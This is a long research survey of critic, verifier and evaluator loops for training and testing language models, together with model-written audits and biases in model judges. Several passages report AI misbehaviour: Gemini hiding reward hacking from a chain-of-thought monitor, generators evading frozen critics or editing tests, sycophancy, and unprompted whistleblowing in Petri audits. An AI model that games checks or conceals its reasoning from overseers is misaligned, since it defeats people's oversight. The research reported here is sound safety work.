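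The method improves on a single verdict because more attempts are more likely to find a real fault, and confirming a fault is easier than finding it. For example, if each analysis has a 20% chance of finding a particular fault, there is a 97% chance that at least one of 16 independent analyses will find it. Training on the resulting label can teach the verifier to find faults in one attempt that previously took many.

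But analyses by the same model are not independent. If the verifier cannot detect a certain kind of fault, all 16 analyses may miss it. The proof then gets a label of 1, and training reinforces the mistake.

In the last two rounds, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgements but give no rate of agreement. Most of the outside information in those rounds came from the experts' earlier grades, which had shaped both the verifier and the meta-verifier.

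### From contest problems to research

After training, the final model wrote 64 proofs for each of the hardest problems and analysed each proof 64 times, a total of 4,096 analyses per problem before any revision. For each of the 64 highest-scoring proofs, it then took eight analyses and used each one to write a revised proof. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 checks, or for at most 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the best proofs.

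| Contest | Result | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (for undergraduates) | 11 of 12 solved, minor errors in the other | 98.3% |

The first two results are at gold-medal level. On the Putnam competition, the model scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. When it did not fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its proof. These results are better evidence than the paper's comparisons with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems, which DeepSeek's own verifier graded. However, they reflect both training and a very large search, and the researchers do not isolate the contribution of meta-verification.

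AI mathematics has since moved beyond contests. Radar Digital reported in December 2026 that AI agents guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano had proved one case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture in number theory, and that a computer had checked the main theorems (*DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture*).

Proof assistants such as Lean provide this kind of check. They require a proof in a formal language and test every step mechanically, so the verdict does not depend on a language model's judgement. Shao and colleagues note that Seed-Prover, which writes formal proofs, also solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. DeepSeekMath-V2 works on proofs in ordinary language, which are easier to write but have no comparable guarantee of correctness.

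### A critic that picks one likely fault

Many tasks have too many requirements to check in full. A biography may contain 30 facts, and a program may have to handle an unlimited number of inputs. *RLAC* (2025), short for reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic, trains a critic to choose what to check. If R(c) is 1 when an output meets requirement c and 0 when it does not, then

output is fully correct = minimum of R(c) over all requirements c

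A single check would be enough to tell whether an output met every requirement if the critic always picked one that the output failed, when there was one. In practice, the critic names one likely fault, such as a wrong date or an input that would crash the program, and an outside validator checks whether it is real. If it is, the critic gets 1 and the generator gets 0; otherwise the scores are reversed.

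The generator and critic therefore have opposed objectives, as in a GAN, but the validator prevents the critic from being rewarded for invented faults. The researchers use direct preference optimization to train the generator to favor outputs that passed the check over those that failed, and the critic to favor confirmed faults over rejected ones.

In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote eight-sentence biographies, a critic picked out suspected errors, and a program called FactScore checked them against Wikipedia. The share of correct facts dipped from 65.3% to 64.1%, because the critic had not yet learned to find real errors, then rose to 88.9%. Training that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed about 439,000 checks, compared with 77,000 when only the suspected errors were checked.

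For programming tasks, the critic proposed test cases. A 7-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions averaged 55.1 on coding benchmarks before this training, 55.9 after training with a full set of tests, and 56.6 after training with RLAC. The two methods' scores differ only slightly, but RLAC used about 192,000 test runs instead of 7.86 million. Its validator for code relied on a simulated solution, so the validator could also be wrong.

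### A rubric writer that learns with the generator

*EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) tries to train a model without an outside check. Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, writes both the answers and a rubric for each question. A frozen model with 1.7 billion parameters scores the answers against the rubric. Training alternates between 50 steps on writing answers, using those scores, and 50 steps on writing rubrics.

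A rubric is useful here if it helps the small judge prefer the better of two answers. Its reward is

0.7 × (judge's score for the better answer − judge's score for the worse one) + 0.3 × (1 if the format is valid)

If a rubric leads the judge to score the better answer 0.8 and the worse one 0.5, its reward is 0.51. With those scores reversed, its reward is 0.09. TAISCORE, the reward for critiques described earlier, instead depends on whether a critique led to a better revision.

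The method needs to know which answer is better, and Li and colleagues use three rules instead of human labels:

- The model's current answer counts as better than one it wrote 20 to 100 training steps earlier.
- An answer to the actual question counts as better than an answer to a question that the model guessed from reading a good answer.
- An answer written with the rubric in view counts as better than one written without it.

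All three rules are plausible assumptions, but none of them verifies that the preferred answer is better. If the generator develops a fault during training, such as padding its answers, the first rule will treat the newer, padded answers as better and reward rubrics that favour padding.

The trained model averaged 69.3% on 12 benchmarks covering mathematics, code, knowledge, instruction following and open-ended writing. The average was 66.7% when GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and 67.5% when an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B wrote them, so training the rubric writer added 1.8 points. The largest gain was on a coding test, where the model scored 86.2% and the next best method 80.5%.

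Li and colleagues describe this as self-improvement without external supervision. The training used no human labels or stronger teacher, but it used about 271,000 existing prompts and what both models had learned in pretraining. Their analysis of the rubrics helps explain how a tiny judge can be useful. The rubric writer learned to include expected intermediate results in the criteria, so the judge could look for a particular value instead of solving the problem. But if the rubric writer gets that value wrong, a correct answer can lose marks for not containing it.

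### Attackers and defenders

Developers use a similar loop to make models safer. An attacker model writes difficult requests, a defender model learns to handle them, and a third model scores the exchange. As the defender improves, the attacker has to find new weaknesses, and the requests that succeed become training data for the defender.

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), one model plays both attacker and defender and learns from both roles. An attacker trained against a fixed defender tended to repeat itself, because similar requests kept earning rewards once one type worked. When the defender also learned, the attacks were 17.8% more diverse by a measure of similarity in meaning. The defender also became substantially more robust across 14 safety benchmarks than one trained on a fixed set of attacks. To preserve the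 model's general abilities, the researchers also fine-tuned it on text it had generated.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) argues for making the attacker and defender separate models. If they share weights, training the defender also changes the attacker, which can make the attacks less varied or lead the attacker to refuse to write them. Their aims also differ but are not exact opposites, so the researchers give each model its own objective and train both with preferences between responses instead of absolute scores.

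The 17.8% figure comes from a comparison with a fixed defender, so it supports letting both sides learn but does not settle whether they should share weights. In either design, if the model that scores the exchanges does not recognise a kind of harm, the attacker gets no reward for exposing it and the defender gets none for avoiding it.

### When the generator learns what the critic misses

Two further experiments in *RLAC* tested what the validator and the critic's training contribute. The table shows the average number of facts in eight-sentence biographies written by a 4-billion-parameter model.

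| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 61.9% |
| Critic with random verdicts from the validator | 19.84 | 12.83 | 60.7% |
| Frozen critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 82.5% |
| Critic that keeps learning | 21.58 | 4.84 | 81.7% |

With random verdicts, training was as likely to reward an invented fault as a real one, and the generator ended up slightly worse than before. Training with the frozen critic produced the highest share of correct facts, largely because the generator wrote fewer facts. Someone who cares only about avoiding errors might prefer that result. Training with the critic that kept learning removed most of the errors and increased the number of correct facts.

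The frozen critic's weakness was clearer in programming. The share of its proposed tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds as the generator adapted to it. The critic's tests became minor variations of earlier ones, and the generator could avoid them by simplifying its programs without fixing the underlying bugs. Frozen discriminators fail in much the same way. When the critic kept learning, the share of tests that exposed a real bug stayed above 39%. On the HumanEval coding benchmark, the generator's score rose from 91.5% to 92.1% with the frozen critic and to 93.3% with the learning one.

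A critic can also do well on tests and still work poorly for training. As one alternative, Li and colleagues tried a reward model that gives each answer a single score. It picked the better answer 86.4% of the time on RewardBench 2, a standard test of such models. But the generator trained on its scores averaged 59.7% on the 12 benchmarks, the lowest result in the comparison. The test uses a fixed set of answers, which may not include the overrated ones that a generator produces during training.

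Continued training cannot teach the verifier to find a type of error that the new labels also miss. In DeepSeekMath-V2, the generator could even lose reward by reporting a flaw that the verifier misses. If the verifier gives a flawed proof a score of 1, the reward formula gives the generator 0.76 for reporting the flaw and scoring itself 0, but it can give 1 for calling the proof complete. The incentive to report flaws therefore covers only those the verifier can find.

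Where a program can check the answer, the developer can limit the critic's influence. Cao and He (2026), in *ExecuCritic*, train a coder and a critic on the same programs and run each program against tests. The critic predicts whether each program will pass and describes the likely problem. For a group of eight programs, the training signal for each one is

A + 0.5 × ρ × S

where A is its test result compared with the group, S is the critic's score compared with the group, and ρ measures how well the critic's ranking agrees with the tests. If the agreement is perfect, ρ is 1 and the critic's score has its full effect. If there is no agreement, ρ is 0 and only the tests count. If the critic ranks the programs backwards, ρ is negative, which reverses its influence.

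With a trained critic, the average score on six coding benchmarks was 48.3%, compared with 44.9% for reinforcement learning on test results alone and 41.2% for a system that prompted a model to review the code without training it. The critic can also rank programs before any tests run, which helped reduce the number of test runs per solved repository task from 18.6 to 10.7. Its score can help distinguish between two programs that both pass, but if every program in a group fails, the tests provide no ranking to check the critic against.

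### When penalties hide faults

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer, and a second model can read it for signs of reward hacking. In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), OpenAI researchers found that a monitor that read the reasoning was much better at detecting reward hacking in coding tasks than one that saw only the model's actions and outputs. Developers could then penalise the model whenever the monitor finds a problem, but the model can avoid that penalty either by not cheating or by leaving the cheating out of its written reasoning.

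Google found evidence of the second response when it accidentally applied such a penalty. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

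*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61% refers to how often hacking-related terms appeared, not to a direct count of shortcuts. Solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. If shortcuts increased by the same proportion, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. A developer who relied on the written reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking when it was growing.

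This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, so the size of the effect may be different in larger runs. But mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, which supports Google's explanation.

The commentator thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes Google's policy that it does not train directly against its monitors or use their output as a training signal. Google does use what the monitors find to fix the training tasks. For example, if a model passes a coding task by editing the tests, developers can make the tests read-only, which removes the shortcut without training the model to hide it.

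## Generator and evaluator agents without retraining

A generator and a critic can also work in a loop without any training, so each new project starts with the same two models. One agent builds something, a second tests it and writes a critique, and the first revises. This repeats until the harness stops the loop.

Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic describes two such loops in *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) and names GANs as the inspiration. The loops resemble GANs mainly in their division of roles. Rajasekaran had found that Claude confidently praised its own work even when a person could see it was mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, which has no equivalent of a software test.

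### Grading web pages

For the design loop, Rajasekaran wrote four criteria and gave them to both agents:

- **Design quality:** the colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole.
- **Originality:** the page reflects deliberate choices, not templates or typical AI patterns such as purple gradients over white cards.
- **Craft:** spacing, contrast and other technical basics are sound.
- **Functionality:** users can find the main actions and complete their tasks.

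The first two criteria counted for more because Claude already did well on the others. Human taste entered the loop through the criteria and through examples with detailed scores in the evaluator's prompt. These examples brought the evaluator's judgements closer to Rajasekaran's and made them more consistent between rounds.

The generator wrote a web page, and the evaluator opened it in a browser using Playwright, a browser-control tool. The evaluator explored the page and took screenshots, then scored it and wrote a critique. The generator then either refined the design or started again in a different style. Each run had 5 to 15 rounds and took up to four hours. In a run to design a website for a Dutch art museum, the ninth version was a polished, dark landing page. The tenth replaced it with a three-dimensional room, where visitors moved between galleries through doorways.

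The evaluator's scores generally rose and then levelled off, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. The wording of the criteria also had unexpected effects. For example, the phrase "the best designs are museum quality" pushed the pages towards one look. Even the first versions, written before any critique, were better than pages produced without the criteria, so the loop accounts for only part of the improvement.

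### Building whole programs

The software version adds a planner, which expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. The planner leaves out detailed technical decisions, because a mistake in them would affect everything built later. The generator then builds one feature at a time, in stages called sprints.

Before each sprint, the generator proposes what it will build and how to test it, and then it and the evaluator revise the proposal until they agree on what counts as done. After the sprint, the evaluator clicks through the running program as a user would and checks the database. It then scores the program's depth, functionality, visual design and code. The sprint fails if any score is below the threshold for that criterion.

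Rajasekaran asked Claude Opus 4.5 to build a program for making retro video games, both as a single agent and in the full harness. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the harness took six hours and cost $200. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but the characters in its games did not respond to the controls. The harness produced a game that Rajasekaran could play, although the character sometimes overlapped a platform and a high wall blocked the way.

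The evaluator's reports were specific. One described a rectangle-fill tool that placed tiles only where the user started and finished dragging. But getting useful reports took several rounds of work. Early versions of the evaluator found real faults, then dismissed them as minor and approved the program. They also tested too superficially. Rajasekaran read the logs for judgements that seemed wrong and rewrote the prompt to correct them. Even the improved evaluator missed bugs in features it had not explored thoroughly.

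This was a single, uncontrolled demonstration. The harness cost 22 times as much to run and included a planner that expanded the request to 16 features, so the comparison does not isolate the evaluator's contribution.

Yan, Su and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of a similar design in *Harness-of-Harness*. One model acts in turn as planner, developer and tester. The tester can run the program but not change it, and its report goes to the planner for the next pass. The researchers used GPT-5.5 on 45 game-building tasks to compare this loop with an ordinary coding agent that they simply told to continue.

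| Development passes | Ordinary agent | Planner, developer and tester |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.6 (2.6 million tokens) | 59.7 (2.9 million) |
| 2 | 55.0 (4.6 million) | 64.8 (5.7 million) |
| 3 | 58.2 (6.3 million) | 71.5 (8.4 million) |

After two passes, the loop scored higher than the ordinary agent did after three, and it used fewer tokens. Most of the advantage appeared in the first pass, before the planner had received any test report, so that part must have come from the planning and the developer's instructions, which included testing each change. When Yan and colleagues withheld the test evidence from the planner, the final score fell from 71.5 to 65.2. Independent testing helped, but it accounted for only about half of the advantage.

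### Why separate roles help

It may seem odd that a second copy of a model can find mistakes that the first copy missed. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same mistake either in a user's message or in the model's own answer and measured how often the model still reached the right result. The "blind spot" is

1 − (accuracy after its own mistake / accuracy after the user's mistake)

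For example, a model that recovers from 80% of the user's mistakes but only 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models without extended reasoning. These models could evidently correct many of the mistakes, but failed to do so when the mistakes were their own. Tsui attributes this to fine-tuning data in which answers rarely include corrections. Adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89%.

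Those mistakes were planted. When Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and failed to correct, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Presenting an error as someone else's can't help a model that lacks the knowledge to recognize it.

Having a model review its own work in a new session may not help much either. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude. Claude's reviews scored 28.6 in a new session and 27.1 in the original one, on a measure that rewards finding real errors and penalises false alarms. The difference was not statistically significant, and the records of Claude's reviews are incomplete. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse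 than the mixed pair, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models.

In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) varied the reviewer but kept the generator, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and its first answers to 100 olympiad problems the same. The generator could revise an answer once if the reviewer rejected it.

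| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52% |
| Same model | 85% | 35% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56% | 2% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 0% | 52% |

The same model caught the most errors but also rejected 18 correct answers. The generator changed three of these, all to wrong answers. Only the 12-point gain with gpt-oss-20b was statistically significant, and the study was too small to show that review by gpt-oss-20b was better than self-review. The weakest reviewer changed no final answers but doubled token use.

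Claude was too lenient in Rajasekaran's early runs, whereas Gemini was too harsh in Tanveer's. Separating the generator from the evaluator makes both faults easier to correct, though it doesn't correct them by itself. A developer can make the evaluator stricter without making the generator hesitant, and can give the evaluator a browser, a rubric or test results. Rajasekaran found it much easier to tune a separate evaluator than to make a generator critical of its own work.

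Anthropic now offers this arrangement to developers. A separate grader checks the agent's work against a rubric without seeing the agent's reasoning. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that this raised task success by up to 10 points in Anthropic's tests, with the largest gains on the hardest problems.

### Correction with and without outside feedback

A model can sometimes improve its answer with no new information, especially when checking is easier than solving. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues tested this in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), using logic puzzles in which the model must label statements true or false so that a formula is satisfied. These puzzles are hard to solve but easy to check. After a second attempt, Mistral Large's accuracy rose from 35% to 65%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, however,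 Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of its answers and changed 13.25% from right to wrong.

Feedback can also reveal a problem that the model would not have found. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model fixed the problem in 70% of flawed responses without the user's feedback and 89% with it. A small model fixed 26% without feedback and 53% with it. The test favours feedback somewhat, because the judge checked whether the revision resolved the user's complaint, which the model saw only when it was given the feedback.

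Accurate feedback is useful only if the generator can act on it. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models writing tasks with strict rules, such as an exact word count. After each draft, a program listed every remaining violation. With up to eight revisions, average success across three types of task ranged from 17.4% for the smallest model to 99.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Failed attempts often returned to an earlier draft word for word. The strongest models can nearly always follow exact feedback on such rules, so for them the quality of the feedback matters more.

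### Small critics for larger agents

An evaluator can also advise a generator while it works. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained critics with 4 or 8 billion parameters to advise larger coding agents, whose weights stay fixed. Every 5 or 10 steps, the critic reads the agent's record so far, identifies errors such as repeating a failed command, and suggests a direction without writing any code. The table shows the share of 500 real software issues that each agent resolved on SWE-bench Verified.

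| Coding agent | No critic | Best trained critic | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8% | 14.4% | 5.6 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0% | 26.2% | 6.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0% | 14.8% | 11.8 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6% | 37.6% | 16.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4% | 34.8% | 14.4 |
| o3-mini | 19.0% | 29.4% | 10.4 |

All six gains are statistically significant, but the agents started from low scores, and some had trouble finishing. Without a critic, GLM-4.7-Flash submitted a solution within the step limit in only 36% of runs, compared with 83% with the best critic. The system reminds agents to submit when they are running out of steps, which may explain part of that gain. For each combination, Gandhi and colleagues report the result from the better of the two intervals between critiques, which slightly favours the critics.

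Training the critic mattered, since an untrained 4-billion-parameter critic lowered GPT-OSS-120B's result from 20.4% to 16.8%. A good critic can also save money by shortening the work. For Qwen3-Next-80B, the average cost per issue fell from $0.08 to $0.03, including the cost of the critic.

When Claude Opus 4.6 acted as critic, it raised Qwen3-32B's result to 26.8% with general advice and 40.6% with detailed advice. But in 23 of the 50 runs with detailed advice, the agent copied more than 30% of its final code from the critic, so the critic was doing much of the generator's job in those runs.

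### When the evaluator stops helping

When Claude Opus 4.6 replaced Opus 4.5, Rajasekaran removed the sprints and had the evaluator test only finished builds. On tasks that the new model already did reliably, the evaluator became unnecessary overhead. It still helped with work near the limit of the model's ability, such as a browser-based music production program. The evaluator found that users could not move clips along the timeline in the first build, and that the record button switched on but captured no sound in the second. It couldn't judge the music because Claude cannot hear.

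That run took 3 hours and 50 minutes and cost $124.70. The three evaluations cost about $10, and the second and third builds cost about $43. Most of the cost of adding an evaluator therefore comes from the extra building it prompts, which is worthwhile only if the faults it finds matter. Rajasekaran reports no single-agent run for comparison.

Other parts of a harness can lose their value in a similar way. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a written plan made weaker models more accurate but mainly reduced cost for stronger ones. Extra rounds can also stop helping before the task is complete. On a test of rebuilding existing programs, Yan and colleagues raised GPT-5.5's score from 60.4 to 65.4 in one pass, but two more passes added only 1.1 points. MiniMax-M3 scored slightly lower after the third pass than after the second.

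### From finished runs to training data

The loop leaves a record of drafts, critiques, test results and revisions, which developers can use for training. Gandhi and colleagues trained their critics this way. They ran coding agents on 500 separate tasks and had Claude Opus 4.6 write a critique at regular intervals. Each critique, paired with the agent's record up to that point, became an example for supervised fine-tuning. The trained critic then wrote 10 critiques at each point, and Claude picked the best and worst to form a preference pair. The researchers kept a pair only if the better critique was both correct and clear and the worse one was not. Test results appeared in the agents' records, but the preference labels came from Claude's judgement.

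Developers could also train the generator on its revisions, but that would make the evaluator's biases harder to remove. If a phrase in the criteria pushes every page towards one look, a developer can delete it before the next run, but a model trained on those pages may keep producing that look after the phrase is gone.

Agents can also learn from past sessions without retraining. In a process Anthropic calls dreaming, a scheduled program reviews those sessions and saves notes on recurring mistakes and useful methods for agents to use in later sessions. Developers can read and correct these notes, which they cannot easily do with a model's weights.

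## Model-written tests, simulated users and model judges

Evaluating a language model requires a test case, a situation in which the model can act, and a score. Other models can now supply all three, so people may do no more than describe the behaviour to look for and read some of the results.

### Writing the tests

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) brought model-written tests to wide attention. Perez and colleagues had language models write 154 sets of questions about traits such as political views and the wish to avoid being shut down. Crowdworkers agreed with 90% to 100% of the models' labels for the answers. The tests showed that larger models were more likely to repeat back a user's opinion.

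Testing an agent takes more preparation than asking such questions, because someone has to invent a workplace, fill it with files, build the tools and read the long transcripts. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), an open-source tool, automates most of this work with three models. An auditor plays the user and simulates the environment, the target is the model being tested, and a judge scores the transcript. A person starts each audit with a seed instruction, usually a few sentences about the situation and the behaviour of interest.

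One of Anthropic's own investigations shows how an audit works:

1. **Behaviour.** The researchers wanted to know when a model reports its employer's wrongdoing to outsiders without instructions to do so.
2. **Scenario.** Their seed instructions placed the target inside a fictional organisation with a routine task, such as summarising documents for a meeting. Evidence of wrongdoing lay deep among the files. The target had an ordinary goal, such as protecting shareholders' interests.
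3. **Probe.** The auditor wrote the target's instructions, invented the files and tools, sent messages and made up the result of each tool call. When an approach failed, it could return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another.
4. **Score.** The judge first quoted the relevant passages, which made it less likely to invent details, then scored the transcript from 1 to 10. The researchers counted only scores of 9 or 10 as whistleblowing.
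5. **Human check.** The researchers read transcripts from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and noticed four factors that might matter. They then ran new audits to test each of them.

Models were much more likely to contact outsiders when they worked autonomously and when the organisation's leaders were involved in the wrongdoing. But some also reported harmless acts. In one scenario, a company dumped clean water into the ocean, and according to its files this was safe but staff should keep it quiet. Models still sometimes reported the company, which suggests that they were partly playing a role in what looked like a story. A high whistleblowing score therefore does not establish that a model would recognise and report real wrongdoing.

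The auditor can also spoil a test. Anthropic found that the auditor sometimes asked leading questions, such as whether any authorities should know, so the target's answer showed how well it picked up on hints. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was the auditor, it confused itself with the target in about 10% of transcripts. Models were also poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch, though good at varying scenarios that a person had written.

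Even so, generated tests can cover more situations and take less time to build. For Petri's first release, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models, far more situations than a small team could build by hand. In an earlier experiment, the company had tested whether models' answers depend on their written reasoning by altering the reasoning to imply the opposite answer and checking whether the answer changed. Building that test by hand took more than an afternoon, but rebuilding it with Petri took about 15 minutes. The researchers could also vary the difficulty by changing the number of logical steps in the questions, and they found that models ignored the altered reasoning more often on easier questions.

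Generation also makes it easier to replace tests that have leaked into training data or that, as Anthropic notes, are no longer useful because models have become too capable. A developer can generate new conversations for each model from the same seed instruction. But the ideas behind them stay the same, so a model trained on similar scenarios may still have an unfair advantage.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that measures one behaviour in depth, whereas Petri explores many. A researcher specifies the behaviour, and the tool generates scenarios and measures how often and how severely the behaviour occurs. Its results correlated strongly with the researchers' own labels and reliably separated ordinary models from ones deliberately made to misbehave. Such models are a useful check on any generated test, because researchers know in advance that they should fail.

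The third version of Petri, from 2026, includes Bloom and lets researchers adjust the auditor and the target separately. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that the results will seem more neutral.

### Predicting what real users will do

Differences between simulated and real users matter more in testing than in training, because a test has to predict how an assistant will perform with real people. Simulated conversations can be useful for training even if real users behave differently.

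Anthropic compared the messages that Petri's auditor wrote as a user with human messages from a large collection of chatbot conversations. The auditor used the word "curious" 233 times as often and "genuine" 183 times as often, and asked 5.8 times as many questions per message. It had these habits even though it had been instructed to write in lowercase with uneven spelling and grammar.

Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026), in *Screen Before You Serve*, tested whether a simulator could be useful despite such differences. They studied an assistant that answers questions about card deliveries at the Brazilian bank Nubank. Their simulator was Snowglobe, a commercial product whose maker employs two of the researchers.

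They started with 8,000 real conversations, using half to configure the simulator and half to test it. The test half contained 1,000 conversations with each of four assistant versions the bank had already deployed. Snowglobe's synthetic customers then held 250 conversations with each version. Snowglobe also simulated the results of tool calls, so no test could reissue a real card. A judge applied the same five pass-or-fail criteria to the real and simulated conversations.

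The synthetic customers were far more talkative than the real ones.

| Customer's side of the conversation | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| 50 words or fewer in total | 89.0% | 22.4% |
| 200 words or more in total | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| Two turns or fewer | 36.8% | 16.4% |
| Six turns or more | 24.0% | 55.0% |

Seven experts from the bank's field also tried to tell 50 real conversations from 50 simulated ones, without seeing the tool calls. They identified 77 of the 100 correctly, when guessing would have given about 50.

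An unrealistic simulator can still rank versions of an assistant correctly if its flaws affect them all in much the same way. Snowglobe correctly identified the best and worst of the four versions but swapped the middle two. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.74, which Alcobaça and colleagues call high. This is weak evidence because, with only four versions, unrelated scores would correlate at least this strongly, positively or negatively, about a quarter of the time. A simpler simulator, built by prompting a model with similar information, ranked the best version last, so Snowglobe's additional planning, such as spreading conversations across different requests and styles, may matter.

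The bank uses simulation to decide which changes to try on real customers. In one round, the researchers tested 29 configurations of a successor to the card-delivery assistant in over 16,000 simulated conversations. They chose an open model, Qwen3.5-122B, even though it failed the criterion on retrieving information in 35.2% of conversations, compared with 2.4% for the existing model. Because of this weakness, they revised the prompt before the live test. The share of sessions that customers completed without asking for human support then rose by 8.82 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction.

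An earlier live test produced a much larger figure, a rise of 36.69 points in the bank's customer-satisfaction score. But it compared the successor, which handles more kinds of request, with the old assistant, so it provides little evidence of how much the simulator contributed. The researchers also report live tests only for candidates that had done well in simulation, so nobody knows how many good candidates the simulator wrongly rejected.

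Development was faster with simulation. The bank took an average of 21.2 days per version for the old assistant and 4.4 days for its successor, although the two projects differed in other ways. But a simulator cannot test the system it replaces, so with synthetic tool results, a fault in the bank's real card system would go unnoticed until the live test.

Simulated users can also inflate scores by leaking information, as in earlier work cited by Alcobaça and colleagues. For example, if a simulated shopper's prompt says that the correct outcome is store credit, the shopper may mention it before the assistant has worked out that it applies. Simulated users can also drift from the goal they were given. A developer can check for both problems by reading transcripts, but only a comparison with real users can establish how much they affect the result.

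### Biases in the score

A model judge shows self-preference when it favours its own text. This is hard to measure because the model's own answer may really be better, so researchers need some other standard of quality. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) used a fixed program to score several models' tool calls and compared the program's scores with those of model judges. When GPT-5.4 judged whether its own calls came in the right order, its scores were biased in its favour by 0.172 on a scale from 0 to 1. The figure for other models' calls was at most 0.008. The effect appeared on only one of four criteria, and the researchers noticed it after the fact, so they treat it as a possible sign of self-preference.

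Another approach is to have several judges score the same text. In Anthropic's first Petri study, five models judged the same transcripts from all 14 targets, so differences in the targets' behaviour cannot explain disagreements between judges. GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini) as less misaligned than the other judges did, but agreed with them more closely about other companies' models. The other judges could have been too harsh on OpenAI's models, but either way the scores would depend on which model family did the judging.

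Preference leakage occurs when a model judge favours a student model trained on data the judge generated. The student may have picked up the judge's style and assumptions, so removing the judge's own answers from a comparison does not prevent the bias. In *Preference Leakage* (2025), Dawei Li and colleagues trained copies of the same base model on answers from different teachers, then had the teachers judge the students. The teachers tended to favour their own students. This bias is easy to overlook because the student and the judge can have different names and come from different companies.

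Position bias is a model judge's preference for an answer because of where it appears. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) measured it by having judges compare each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped the second time. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times on only 65% of pairs of similar answers, and most of its inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. A developer can reduce the problem by running both orders and recording a tie when the verdicts disagree.

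Length bias is a preference for longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained lists and padded each one with a reworded copy of its list. GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. These judges are now old, but the design remains useful because it changes length without adding information. Penalising answers for length alone would be a poor remedy, since a longer answer is sometimes better.

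A judge can also be inconsistent without being biased. When Anthropic had the same model score a Petri transcript twice, the two sets of scores typically correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Averaging repeated scores reduces this inconsistency, but not biases such as self-preference.

### Judging with and without a reference

AgentJudgeBench tests how much a correct answer helps a judge. It contains 3,808 synthetic records about business tasks, each with a request, a list of 8 to 19 tools, and a reference sequence of tool calls. Programs checked that every reference was consistent and that the request contained the necessary information. Requests come in easy, medium and hard versions, which get vaguer while the correct calls stay the same. Reviewers unanimously confirmed the step from medium to hard for 93.9% of records but the step from easy to medium for only 58.1%, so the medium tier is a less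 reliable measure of difficulty.

Five models attempted the tasks. Verma and colleagues then had six judges give each attempt 0, 0.5 or 1 on four criteria: the choice of tools, their inputs, the order of the calls, and whether the calls covered the whole request. Each judge scored the attempts both with and without the reference. A fixed program also scored them against the reference. For each criterion, the judge's agreement with the program is

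1 − |program's score − judge's score|

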